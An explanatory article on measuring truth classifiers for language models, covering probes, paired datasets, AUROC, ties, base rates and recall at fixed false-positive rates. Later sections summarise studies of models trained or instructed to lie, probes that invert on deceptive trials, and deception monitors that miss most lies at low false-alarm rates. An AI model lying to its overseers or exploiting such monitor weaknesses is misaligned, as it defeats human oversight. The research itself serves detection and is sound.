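# AUROC and paired accuracy as measures of true-versus-false classifiers

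## What is a truth classifier, and how are its test statements paired?

A truth classifier is a rule that gives each statement or answer a score, intended to be higher when the statement is true. Much current work on such classifiers concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a reliable score for truth would help anyone who depends on their output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get a verdict from a model. One is to query the model for the probability of a statement. The other is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally while processing the statement.

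Researchers test a truth classifier on statements whose truth they already know. They often write these in pairs, one true and one false, about the same entity (a person, place or thing), such as "Agadir is in Morocco" and "Agadir is in Ecuador". Two measures suit such test sets. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher than its false partner. Ties count half in both. The same scores can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and much of the reason is how the test set was built.

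### From a sentence to a label

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses the true statement "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" as its worked example. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The paper's diagram shows nine tokens for this sentence, one for each of the eight words and one for the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list based on the tokens before it. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so the nine tokens produce 36,864 activations at each layer.

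A simple probe uses one row of one such table, usually the row for the last token. This is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so only the last position comes after the rest of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found some direct support for it. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by a cue to answer TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced the model's activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer towards TRUE. Replacements at the statement's final word and its full stop were among those that moved it most.

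The full stop has another advantage over the final word. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the final word, the main patterns of variation sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad doubt that the last token is generally the right place to take activations, and their probe uses every token in the sentence.

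A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If x is the row of activations, θ the list of weights and b the constant, then

score = θ · x + b.

Suppose the Agadir sentence scores 1.7. If the threshold (the score above which a statement counts as true) is zero, the probe labels the sentence true. Many probes also pass the score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The 1.7 becomes about 0.85, the threshold becomes 0.5, and the statements keep the same order. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in the later version of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn against using the 0.85 as a probability. The raw score is a distance from a dividing surface, and converting it to a value between 0 and 1 does not ensure that 85% of the statements that score 0.85 are true.

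The probe's score is compared with a label from an atlas or a database. The label records whether Agadir is in Morocco, for example, but not whether the model learned that in training. A low score for a true statement can therefore result from a poor probe or from a model that never learned the fact.

### Where the weights come from

The weights come from a training set of statements with known labels. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes the possible result as a "truth direction", a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Papers in this area often use two simple methods to find one.

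Logistic regression fits θ and b to make the known labels as probable as possible under the formula above. Confident mistakes reduce this probability the most, so the statements that the current weights get badly wrong have the most influence on how the weights change.

The difference of class means needs no search. θ is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. They also multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements. This correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth.

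Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the truth direction partly overlaps with the direction of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to avoid interference from that feature, while the difference of means stays on the truth direction. Finding the direction also does not determine the constant b. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that many of their training sets left the best value of b undetermined, which is one reason to use measures that depend only on the order of the scores and need no threshold.

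A probe can be nonlinear. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network with three hidden layers and called the method SAPLMA.

A probe will score better on the statements used to set its weights than on new ones, so researchers divide their data. Training data set the weights. Validation data are for choosing between alternatives, such as which layer to use or where to put the threshold. Test data are used for neither purpose, and the reported result comes from them. The choice of layer matters enough to need its own data. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers per model, and Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tried all of them. Aiersilan capped each dataset at 400 items and split it 70:10:20, which leaves at most 80 items for the test. Savcisens and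 Eliassi-Rad used roughly 55% for training, 25% for testing, and the remaining 20% for calibrating the probe's confidence. Azaria and Mitchell divided their data by subject, training on five topics and testing on the sixth, so that a probe could not succeed by learning the peculiarities of one topic. Paired statements make dividing the data harder, because a random split can put one statement of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data.

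### How a true statement gets its false partner

The most common way to build a pair is to keep the entity and change the attribute. Azaria and Mitchell started from tables with one row per entity. From the row for hydrogen they wrote "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They then took the value from another row to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", drawing again if the two values matched. They used this method for cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Their full dataset, True-False, has 6,084 sentences.

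Swapping the attribute keeps the entity and sentence template the same but changes the attribute word, which can reveal whether the statement is true. For example, a set might have 100 cities, with 40 in China and two in each of 30 other countries. If each city's false country were drawn uniformly, about 2 false statements would end in "China", compared with 40 true ones, and a probe could score well by detecting the word. To guard against this in their *cities* set, Marks and Tegmark drew false countries in proportion to their frequency among the true statements. In the example, this would produce about 24 false statements ending in "China", still fewer than the 40 true ones because a Chinese city can't draw China as its false country.

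The swap can also change how plausible a statement is. "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" is a more likely string of words than the same sentence with Ecuador, whether or not a model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 in *cities* between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

Negation breaks the link between plausible wording and truth. Adding "not" to a true statement gives it a false partner with the same entity and attribute, such as "The city of Agadir is not located in Morocco". Plausible wording now tends to go with falsehood, since a model that has just processed "The city of Paris is not in" still rates "France" as the most likely country to follow. In *neg_cities*, the negated version of *cities*, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63. If a test set held only true statements and their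 negations, all of the false items and none of the true ones would contain "not". Dataset builders therefore negate false statements as well. The city set of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has 1,392 true and 1,358 false affirmative statements, and 1,376 true and 1,374 false negated ones, so the presence of "not" is almost useless for predicting the label.

The remaining construction pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Aiersilan paired the standard correct answer to each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers imitate plausible human errors, with one randomly chosen incorrect answer. In HaluEval-QA, the wrong answers are machine-written, and a passage of background knowledge precedes the question. The paired answers in these datasets can differ in length, phrasing and tone as well as truth, which is a weakness if, for example, the wrong answers tend to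 be longer. Aiersilan's synthetic set limits such differences strictly, using pairs about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets that differ in a single meaningful token.

### Complete, uneven and one-sided sets

A set is fully paired when each entity has exactly one true and one false item. *Cities* fits this definition, with 1,496 statements about 748 cities. The *counterfact* set that Marks and Tegmark adapted from earlier work also fits if each original statement counts as an entity, because they kept a true and a false version of each, for 31,960 rows in all. An entity can also belong to several pairs. Azaria and Mitchell have 930 sentences about chemical elements, and only 118 elements are known, so each must appear about eight times on average.

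In other sets, an entity can have unequal numbers of true and false statements. When several countries have a city of the same name, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write a true statement for each country, so a name like Valencia (in Spain and in Venezuela) can have more true statements than false. The imbalance is more extreme in Marks and Tegmark's *larger_than* set, which has statements of the form "x is larger than y". It pairs each of the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten with every other, in both orders, which makes 1,980 statements. Half of them are true, but the split can be very uneven among statements that begin with the same number. "Fifty-two is larger than ..." is true once and false 43 times, and every statement that begins with "Fifty-one" is false.

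Questions with many right and wrong answers also have unequal numbers of each. Researchers sometimes trim the answers. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a LessWrong forum post that compares probes, keeps one true and one false answer per question in some of its datasets.

In other sets, each entity appears in only one class. For *sp_en_trans*, Marks and Tegmark took a list of common Spanish words, gave half of them their correct English meaning and the other half a random wrong one, and deleted ambiguous cases by hand. The set includes a false statement that "silla" means "neighbor", but no true statement about "silla". A probe could in principle classify these items correctly by memorising which Spanish words go with which label, if the same words appeared again in the test.

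A dataset can be balanced between true and false statements without pairing them. Marks and Tegmark balanced *common_claim*, a set of assorted claims written by a language model, by discarding surplus true statements. For statements that join two claims about cities with "and", they made each claim true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that the whole statement is true half the time.

### What pairing does to the scores

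Full pairing balances the set automatically. With one true and one false statement for each of 748 cities, a classifier that labels everything true gets exactly half of the statements right. However, the statements in a pair are not independent. The two Agadir statements share nearly all their words, so their activations are similar, and whatever makes a probe score one of them high (a famous city, an unusual name) will tend to raise the other's score. Their labels are also linked, because if one is true, the other is false. The number of cities is therefore a better guide to how much evidence the set contains than the number of statements.

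Pairing also helps a difference-of-means probe in a way that is easy to overestimate. On a fully paired training set, the difference between the two class averages equals the average of the differences within pairs:

θ = mean(x_true) − mean(x_false) = mean(x_true − x_false).

Any component that Agadir contributes equally to both of its statements cancels in the subtraction, so it does not enter θ. The probe scores a single new sentence without this subtraction, so the contribution of that sentence's city to the activations shifts the score unless it is perpendicular to θ.

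We can test the same scores in two ways, by checking whether true statements rank above false ones in general, or whether the true statement about a given entity ranks above the false one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Agadir is in Morocco", 0.7 to "Agadir is in Ecuador", 0.5 to "Mâcon is in France" and 0.3 to "Mâcon is in Ecuador". It ranks the statements correctly for each city, but the false statement about Agadir scores higher than the true one about Mâcon, so no single threshold labels all four correctly.

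Which ranking matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between two candidate answers to one question only needs the classifier to rank those two correctly. Someone judging single sentences about unrelated things needs it to rank true statements above false ones in general, and usually needs a workable threshold too. A researcher can check both rankings on *cities*, but the ranking within an entity is undefined on *sp_en_trans* because no Spanish word there has both a true and a false statement.

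## What does AUROC measure?

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of true statements that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of false statements that do. A lower threshold accepts more true statements but usually more false ones too.

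### From scores to a curve

Suppose a probe scores four true statements 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four false statements 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. All eight are about different entities, so there are no matched pairs. The threshold starts above 0.9, where the probe accepts nothing, and moves down past one score at a time. Each newly accepted statement raises the true-positive rate by 0.25 if it is true, or the false-positive rate by 0.25 if it is false.

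| Score just passed | Statement | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | true | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | false | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | true | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | true | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | false | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | true | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | false | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | false | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the false-positive rate horizontally and the true-positive rate vertically gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed for radar receivers during the Second World War. The area under the curve consists of four rectangles, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the total area is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

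We can get the same number by comparing every true statement with every false one. Each horizontal step of the curve belongs to one false statement, and the step's height is the share of true statements that the threshold has already passed, which are those that outscore the false statement. One true statement outscores the false statement at 0.8, three outscore the one at 0.4, and all four outscore the other two. True statements therefore win 12 of the 16 comparisons, or 0.75. The area averages these shares over the false statements, so it equals the probability that a random true statement outscores a random false one. Hanley and McNeil described this for medical tests in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, with diseased and healthy patients in place of true and false statements. They noted that the Wilcoxon statistic, already well studied,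 estimates the same probability. The number of wins, 12 in the example, is an equivalent statistic called the Mann-Whitney U.

With ties included, the formula is

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of true items × number of false items).

If the false statement at 0.4 had scored 0.6, it would have tied with a true statement, and the total would be 11.5 out of 16, or about 0.72. On the plot, the threshold would pass both statements at once, so the curve would rise diagonally and leave half of a small rectangle beneath it. Because ties count as half, a classifier that gives every statement the same score gets 0.5, rather than the 1 it would get if ties counted as wins.

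Ties are very common when a classifier, such as a chatbot, answers only "true" or "false". In that case, the AUROC is the average of the share of true statements it labels true and the share of false statements it labels false. A chatbot that gets 80% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones right has an AUROC of 0.7.

### What the ranking leaves out

If we add 0.5 to every score in the example, every comparison has the same result, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But a threshold of 0.5 then classifies all eight statements as true, and accuracy falls from 0.75 (six of eight correct) to 0.5. Something similar could happen if a researcher chose a threshold using statements about cities and then applied the probe to statements about chemical elements, where all of its scores happened to be higher. A high AUROC on the elements would show that a good threshold exists, but the researcher would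 need labelled statements about elements to find it.

*Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order, such as applying the logistic function, doesn't affect it. AUROC therefore can't show whether scores are calibrated, for example whether about 80% of the statements that score 0.8 are true. A classifier that gave every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have an AUROC of 1, but its scores would be badly calibrated.

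AUROC also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In the example, ranking 0.3 above 0.2 counts as much as ranking 0.9 above 0.1, though slightly rewording either statement in the first pair might reverse their order. Accuracy has a similar limitation because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. AUROC also doesn't account for the base rate, which affects what fraction of the accepted statements are true.

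Two classifiers can have the same AUROC and suit different uses. Suppose a second probe ranks eight statements in the order true, true, false, false, true, true, false, false. Like the original probe, it wins 12 of 16 comparisons. The second probe is better for a user who can't accept any false statements, because it accepts half of the true statements before the first false one, while the original accepts only a quarter. The original is better for a user who can tolerate accepting one of the four false statements, because it then accepts three quarters of the true statements, while the second accepts half. The two ROC curves therefore cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects curves to cross often, since researchers usually compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a comparison on ten datasets in which one classifier had the best curve throughout on only one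 dataset.

### The formula for normally distributed scores

Sometimes a single number determines the whole curve. Suppose the scores of true statements and of false statements both follow normal distributions, with different means and the same standard deviation σ. The distance between the means in units of σ is

d′ = (mean of true scores − mean of false scores) / σ.

The symbol d′, pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Swets explains that the model behind d′ assumes normal distributions of equal variance.

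To get from d′ to AUROC, draw one true score and one false score independently and subtract the second from the first. The mean of the difference is d′ × σ. Its variance is 2σ², because the variances of independent quantities add. The true statement wins when the difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

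The formula contains √2 because it describes a comparison between two statements. A classifier that labels a single statement, using a threshold halfway between the two means, is right with a probability of only Φ(d′/2), or 0.84 for a d′ of 2. Psychologists call the single-item task a yes/no experiment and the paired task a two-alternative forced choice, in which the observer knows that exactly one of two stimuli contains the signal and picks one. An observer who always picks the stimulus with the higher score will be right with a probability equal to the AUROC, whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

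An AUROC of 0.92 can make a classifier look better at judging single statements than it is. Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider the forced-choice interpretation hardly relevant to most classification problems, because objects rarely come in pairs with one known to be from each class. Two candidate answers to one question do form such a pair, but they aren't independent draws, so paired accuracy is the more direct measure for them.

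*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the formula to truth probes, replacing σ² with the average of the two classes' variances. It trains probes at every layer of a model and averages their scores to predict, before the model generates anything, whether a statement or forthcoming answer is true. The paper compares this plain average with a weighted average fitted to maximise the separation between the classes. Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the plain average achieved at least 91.7% of the weighted average's separation, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.72 percentage points. However, AUROC is not very sensitive to differences between very good classifiers. Under the formula, raising d′ from 3 to 4 increases AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.998.

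### Values below 0.5

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A lower value means that false statements tend to outscore true ones. If we swap the labels in the example, all 12 wins become losses and the AUROC becomes 4/16, or 0.25. Swapping the labels always changes the AUROC from x to 1 − x, and so does multiplying every score by −1. Some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, do both by giving higher scores to false statements and treating those as the class to detect, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

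A value near 0 therefore shows strong separation in the wrong direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports such values from a controlled game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so the letter it is supposed to give does not predict the secret bit.

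Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. He then trained a logistic-regression probe on ally trials only to recover the true bit from the activations at the end of the prompt. The two classes are trials whose bit is 1 and trials whose bit is 0. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs. Each run had about 150 rival test trials. If half of them had each bit, the probe ranked only about 34 of some 5,600 pairs correctly.

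On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could equally be detecting the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. When he trained a second probe on ally and rival trials together, it scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the activations still contained the bit. Reversing the first probe would correct its ranking on rival trials but spoil it on ally trials, where it was already correct.

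The second probe had the advantage of about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying might not have. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have recovered a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial could still recover the bit in later layers, but none of the models he tested deceived reliably in that version.

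Probes trained only on ally trials didn't always invert. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu instructed to deceive rivals, two probes with perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A good result on data where truth and the prescribed answer coincide doesn't show which one the probe tracks.

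Averaging can also hide inversion. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on one dataset and 0.9 on another has a mean of 0.5, the same as random scores, though it separates the classes well on both. Jayabahu cites a study of deception probes in which the mean over four models fell to 0.376 after further training. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the mean alone is a poor guide to any one result. He doesn't claim that aliasing explains that study.

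### Fixing the sign in advance

Some probes are unsupervised, meaning that researchers choose the direction without using truth labels, for example by taking the direction along which activations vary most. If true and false statements separate along this direction, the true ones might be at either end. The unlabelled data can't settle which, because the weights θ and −θ fit it equally well.

Reversing a classifier's scores whenever its AUROC on the test set is below 0.5 inflates the result, because it uses the test labels to choose between two classifiers. With four true and four false statements in random order, the AUROC averages 0.5 without this reversal and 0.675 with it. With 50 of each, the average with reversal is about 0.55.

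The bias shrinks as the test set grows, but reversing scores separately for each test set has a more serious problem. A researcher who did this would report Jayabahu's ally-only probe at 0.994 on rival trials, even though the probe as he trained it gets nearly every comparison on those trials wrong.

The probe's sign should come from labelled examples outside the test set and stay the same for every test. One true and one false statement are enough to choose a sign, but the chance of choosing correctly equals the AUROC of the correctly oriented probe. If that AUROC is 0.75, a single pair will give the wrong sign a quarter of the time, so it is worth using more examples. Guo and colleagues fix the direction of their scores on the training data before evaluation.

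### Hand's objection and the reply

Using AUROC to choose between classifiers is more controversial. Hand argues that AUROC implicitly weights errors differently for each classifier. A truth classifier can accept a false statement or reject a true one, and how bad each error is relative to the other depends on the use. If this is known, there is a best threshold. For example, if scores are calibrated and accepting a false statement is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the best threshold is 0.9.

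Often nobody knows the costs in advance. A reasonable approach is then to take a range of plausible cost ratios, find the loss at the best threshold for each, and average. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind. If p is the proportion of true statements, then, in the notation that he and Anagnostopoulos later used,

average loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC).

This result requires weighting each threshold by how many of the classifier's own scores fall there. Suppose one calibrated classifier gives mostly scores near 0.5 and another gives mostly scores near 0.1 and 0.9. The first classifier's AUROC then mainly reflects situations in which the two errors are about equally serious, while the second's mainly reflects those in which one error is about nine times as serious as the other. But the relative seriousness of the errors depends on how the classifier is used, so it doesn't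 change when a researcher replaces one probe with another. Hand likens comparing classifiers by AUROC to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height. His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of relative seriousness for all classifiers.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the derivation but dispute the assumption that users always find the best threshold. A threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on new data. They instead pick a test item at random and use its score as the threshold, and they choose the relative cost separately, with all values equally likely. For balanced classes, the expected loss is then

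(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

for every classifier, so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. An AUROC of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.375. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 0.25, because many of the randomly chosen thresholds are bad ones.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, reply that AUROC is coherent on this interpretation but rarely appropriate. Choosing thresholds this way assumes that a user is as likely to want to flag almost nothing as almost everything. Performance at a threshold that flags 90% of sentences is irrelevant to an editor who has time to check only the most doubtful 5%.

 

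Both sides accept that AUROC measures how well scores separate two classes, and this separation is what matters when researchers ask whether a model's activations contain information about truth. The dispute matters more when people use AUROC to choose which classifier to use. For that choice, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend starting from what the user knows about base rates and how harmful each kind of error is, applying the threshold-choice methods that fit this knowledge, and comparing the expected losses.

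## How does the balance of true and false statements affect AUROC?

The proportion of true statements in a test set does not affect the expected AUROC, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. AUROC compares a random true statement with a random false one, however many of each the test set contains. For example, the first probe in the previous section scored the true statement higher in 12 of the 16 pairs formed from four true and four false statements, for an AUROC of 0.75. With ten copies of each false statement, it would do so in 120 of 160 pairs, and the AUROC would still be 0.75.

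Accuracy does depend on the proportion. If p is the proportion of true statements, then

accuracy = p × (share of true statements labelled true) + (1 − p) × (share of false statements labelled false).

If 95% of the statements in a set are true, a classifier that labels everything true has an accuracy of 95%. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a true statement and a false one is a tie. A chatbot that correctly labels 80% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones is better at telling them apart, with an AUROC of 0.7, but its accuracy on this set is 79%.

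Changing the balance of a test set can also change the distribution of scores within each class, because researchers usually add new statements rather than copy existing ones, and the new statements may be easier or harder to classify. Suppose true statements outscore 95% of the false statements about cities but only 70% of those about chemical elements. If the two topics supply equal numbers of false statements, the AUROC is 0.825. If a researcher then adds false statements about elements until they make up 90% of the false class, the AUROC falls to 0.725. The proportion of true statements also falls, but the drop in AUROC comes entirely from the harder mix of false statements.

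### When the mix of topics changes

Changing the mix can also change which of two classifiers has the higher AUROC. This can happen when one is better on cities and the other on elements. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) show in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that it can happen even when one classifier is better on every topic.

The construction uses three topics, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. Classifier A gives false statements a score of 4, 8 or 12, depending on the topic, and true statements one point more. Its AUROC is therefore 1 within each topic, but when it compares statements from different topics, the one from the higher-scoring topic always scores higher, so the true statement does so only half the time. Classifier B ignores the topic. It gives every false statement 0, and gives true statements 1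 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise, so its AUROC is about 0.71 on any mix. On an equal mix of two topics, A's AUROC is 0.75, because half of the comparisons are within a topic. On an equal mix of all three, it is 0.67, which is lower than B's. A researcher who tested each topic separately, and then every mix of two topics, would have found A better every time.

To see whether such reversals occur in practice, Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers that a language model, Stable LM 2 12B, gave to questions from four benchmarks. They compared all 595 pairs of 35 methods for estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong. They used about half of the answers to choose the better method in each pair and the rest to check the choice. In the second half, the chosen method scored higher on all four benchmarks in 239 pairs, but in 66 of these it scored lower on some mix of the benchmarks.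 In one pair, the chosen method scored at least 0.014 higher on each benchmark and 0.080 higher on an equal mix, but 0.079 lower on another mix.

The 66 reversals came from differences in score scale between benchmarks. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each benchmark eliminated all 66. This correction requires knowing which group each item belongs to, and it can discard useful information about which groups contain more errors.

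The number of reversals also depends on how answers are judged correct. For one benchmark, the original labels required an exact match of wording. Of 62 reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three ways of labelling the answers. A test on images was more reassuring. Its groups were four families of image corruption, such as blur and noise, and it compared four confidence scores in pairs at three levels of severity, for a total of 18 comparisons. In 15 of these, one score won on every family in one set of images, and the same score also won on every mix of families in a separate set. Neither test reweighted levels of difficulty, but the same arithmetic would apply to, say, famous and obscure cities.

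### How imbalance increases the uncertainty

Imbalance leaves the expected AUROC alone but makes any one measurement of it less certain. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of positives (items of the class to detect) and n₀ the number of negatives, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

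Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. These terms are necessary because comparisons that share an item are not independent. A positive with an unusually low score will probably lose many of its comparisons at once.

Q₁ and Q₂ can come from the data, but there is also a common shortcut that needs only the AUROC:

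Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 100 items in each class,

SE² = (0.16 + 99 × 0.0267 + 99 × 0.0711) / 10,000 = 0.00098,

so the standard error is about 0.031, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86. If the 10,000 comparisons had been independent, the standard error would have been only 0.004.

Now suppose the same 200 items consist of 10 positives and 190 negatives. Then

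SE² = (0.16 + 9 × 0.0267 + 189 × 0.0711) / 1,900 = 0.0073,

and the standard error is about 0.085. The interval runs from 0.63 to 0.97, which is too wide to distinguish a poor classifier from an excellent one. Collecting more negatives would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would be 0.084, because each of the ten positives still determines a tenth of the AUROC.

The shortcut assumes that the scores have exponential distributions. If they were normal with equal variances, the standard error would still be about 0.031 for the balanced set, but about 0.071 for the imbalanced one. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* uses 40 datasets from drug research to compare the shortcut with a method that uses the full set of scores. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on datasets with only 8 and 16 positives, where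 either could be inaccurate.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis of medical imaging studies, cautions that the formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from the same patient. Statements that share an entity raise the same problem and need a different calculation.

### What a balanced test hides

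People who monitor a language model usually want to find its false statements, so false statements are now the positives. The classifier flags a statement when its truth score is low enough. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of false statements it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of true statements it flags. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and someone applies it to 10,000 statements.

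| | Half are false | 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 5,000 | 100 |
| False statements flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| True statements | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| True statements flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in both columns, as is the AUROC. But when only 1% of the statements are false, about eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. We can get the same result from odds:

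odds that a flagged statement is false = odds before flagging × (recall / false-positive rate).

Here a flag multiplies the odds by nine, which turns 1 to 99 into 1 to 11. To reach 90% precision at this base rate with the same recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a hundredth of its current rate.

A balanced test can measure recall and the false-positive rate, and anyone who also knows the base rate in actual use can calculate precision from them. But AUROC alone does not give those two rates, and precision measured on a balanced test applies only at a base rate of 50%.

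### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

One remedy is to choose the highest false-positive rate that users would tolerate, such as 1%, set the threshold to give that rate, and report the recall. Like AUROC, this recall does not depend on the base rate as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from only one class.

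If the scores are normal with equal variances, the recall at a 1% false-positive rate is Φ(d′ − 2.33), where d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a recall of 37%, and an AUROC of 0.983 to a recall of 75%. Recall on real scores can be much lower. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents, which uses the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes transcripts of another model, Gemini. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, for which the formula predicts a recall of about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate, but its actual recall was 18.9%. At a 2% false-positive rate, its recall was 56.8%.

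The comparison with the formula is rough because this test measures the false-positive rate per turn but recall per transcript. If a system raised an alarm whenever it flagged any turn, and false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% false-positive rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about a third of harmless 20-turn transcripts.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a smaller shortfall for lies told by models with hidden goals. Across eight such models, three detection methods had median AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94. At thresholds meant to give 2% false positives, their median recalls were 39% to 43%, while the normal formula predicts 44% to 56%. The thresholds turned out slightly stricter than intended, which may account for some of the difference.

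Results are much worse when the test data differ from the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on unfamiliar data. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive examples, compared with 1% for random flagging. Even the probe with an AUROC of 0.72, which looks moderately useful, missed more than 90% of the deceptive examples at that false-positive rate.

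Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate also needs many negatives. With fewer than 100, a single false alarm exceeds 1%, so the same paper gives no figure for such sets. Even with 200 negatives, the rate is uncertain. If a threshold flags 2 of them, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The reported recall may therefore come from a threshold whose underlying rate is considerably above or below 1%.

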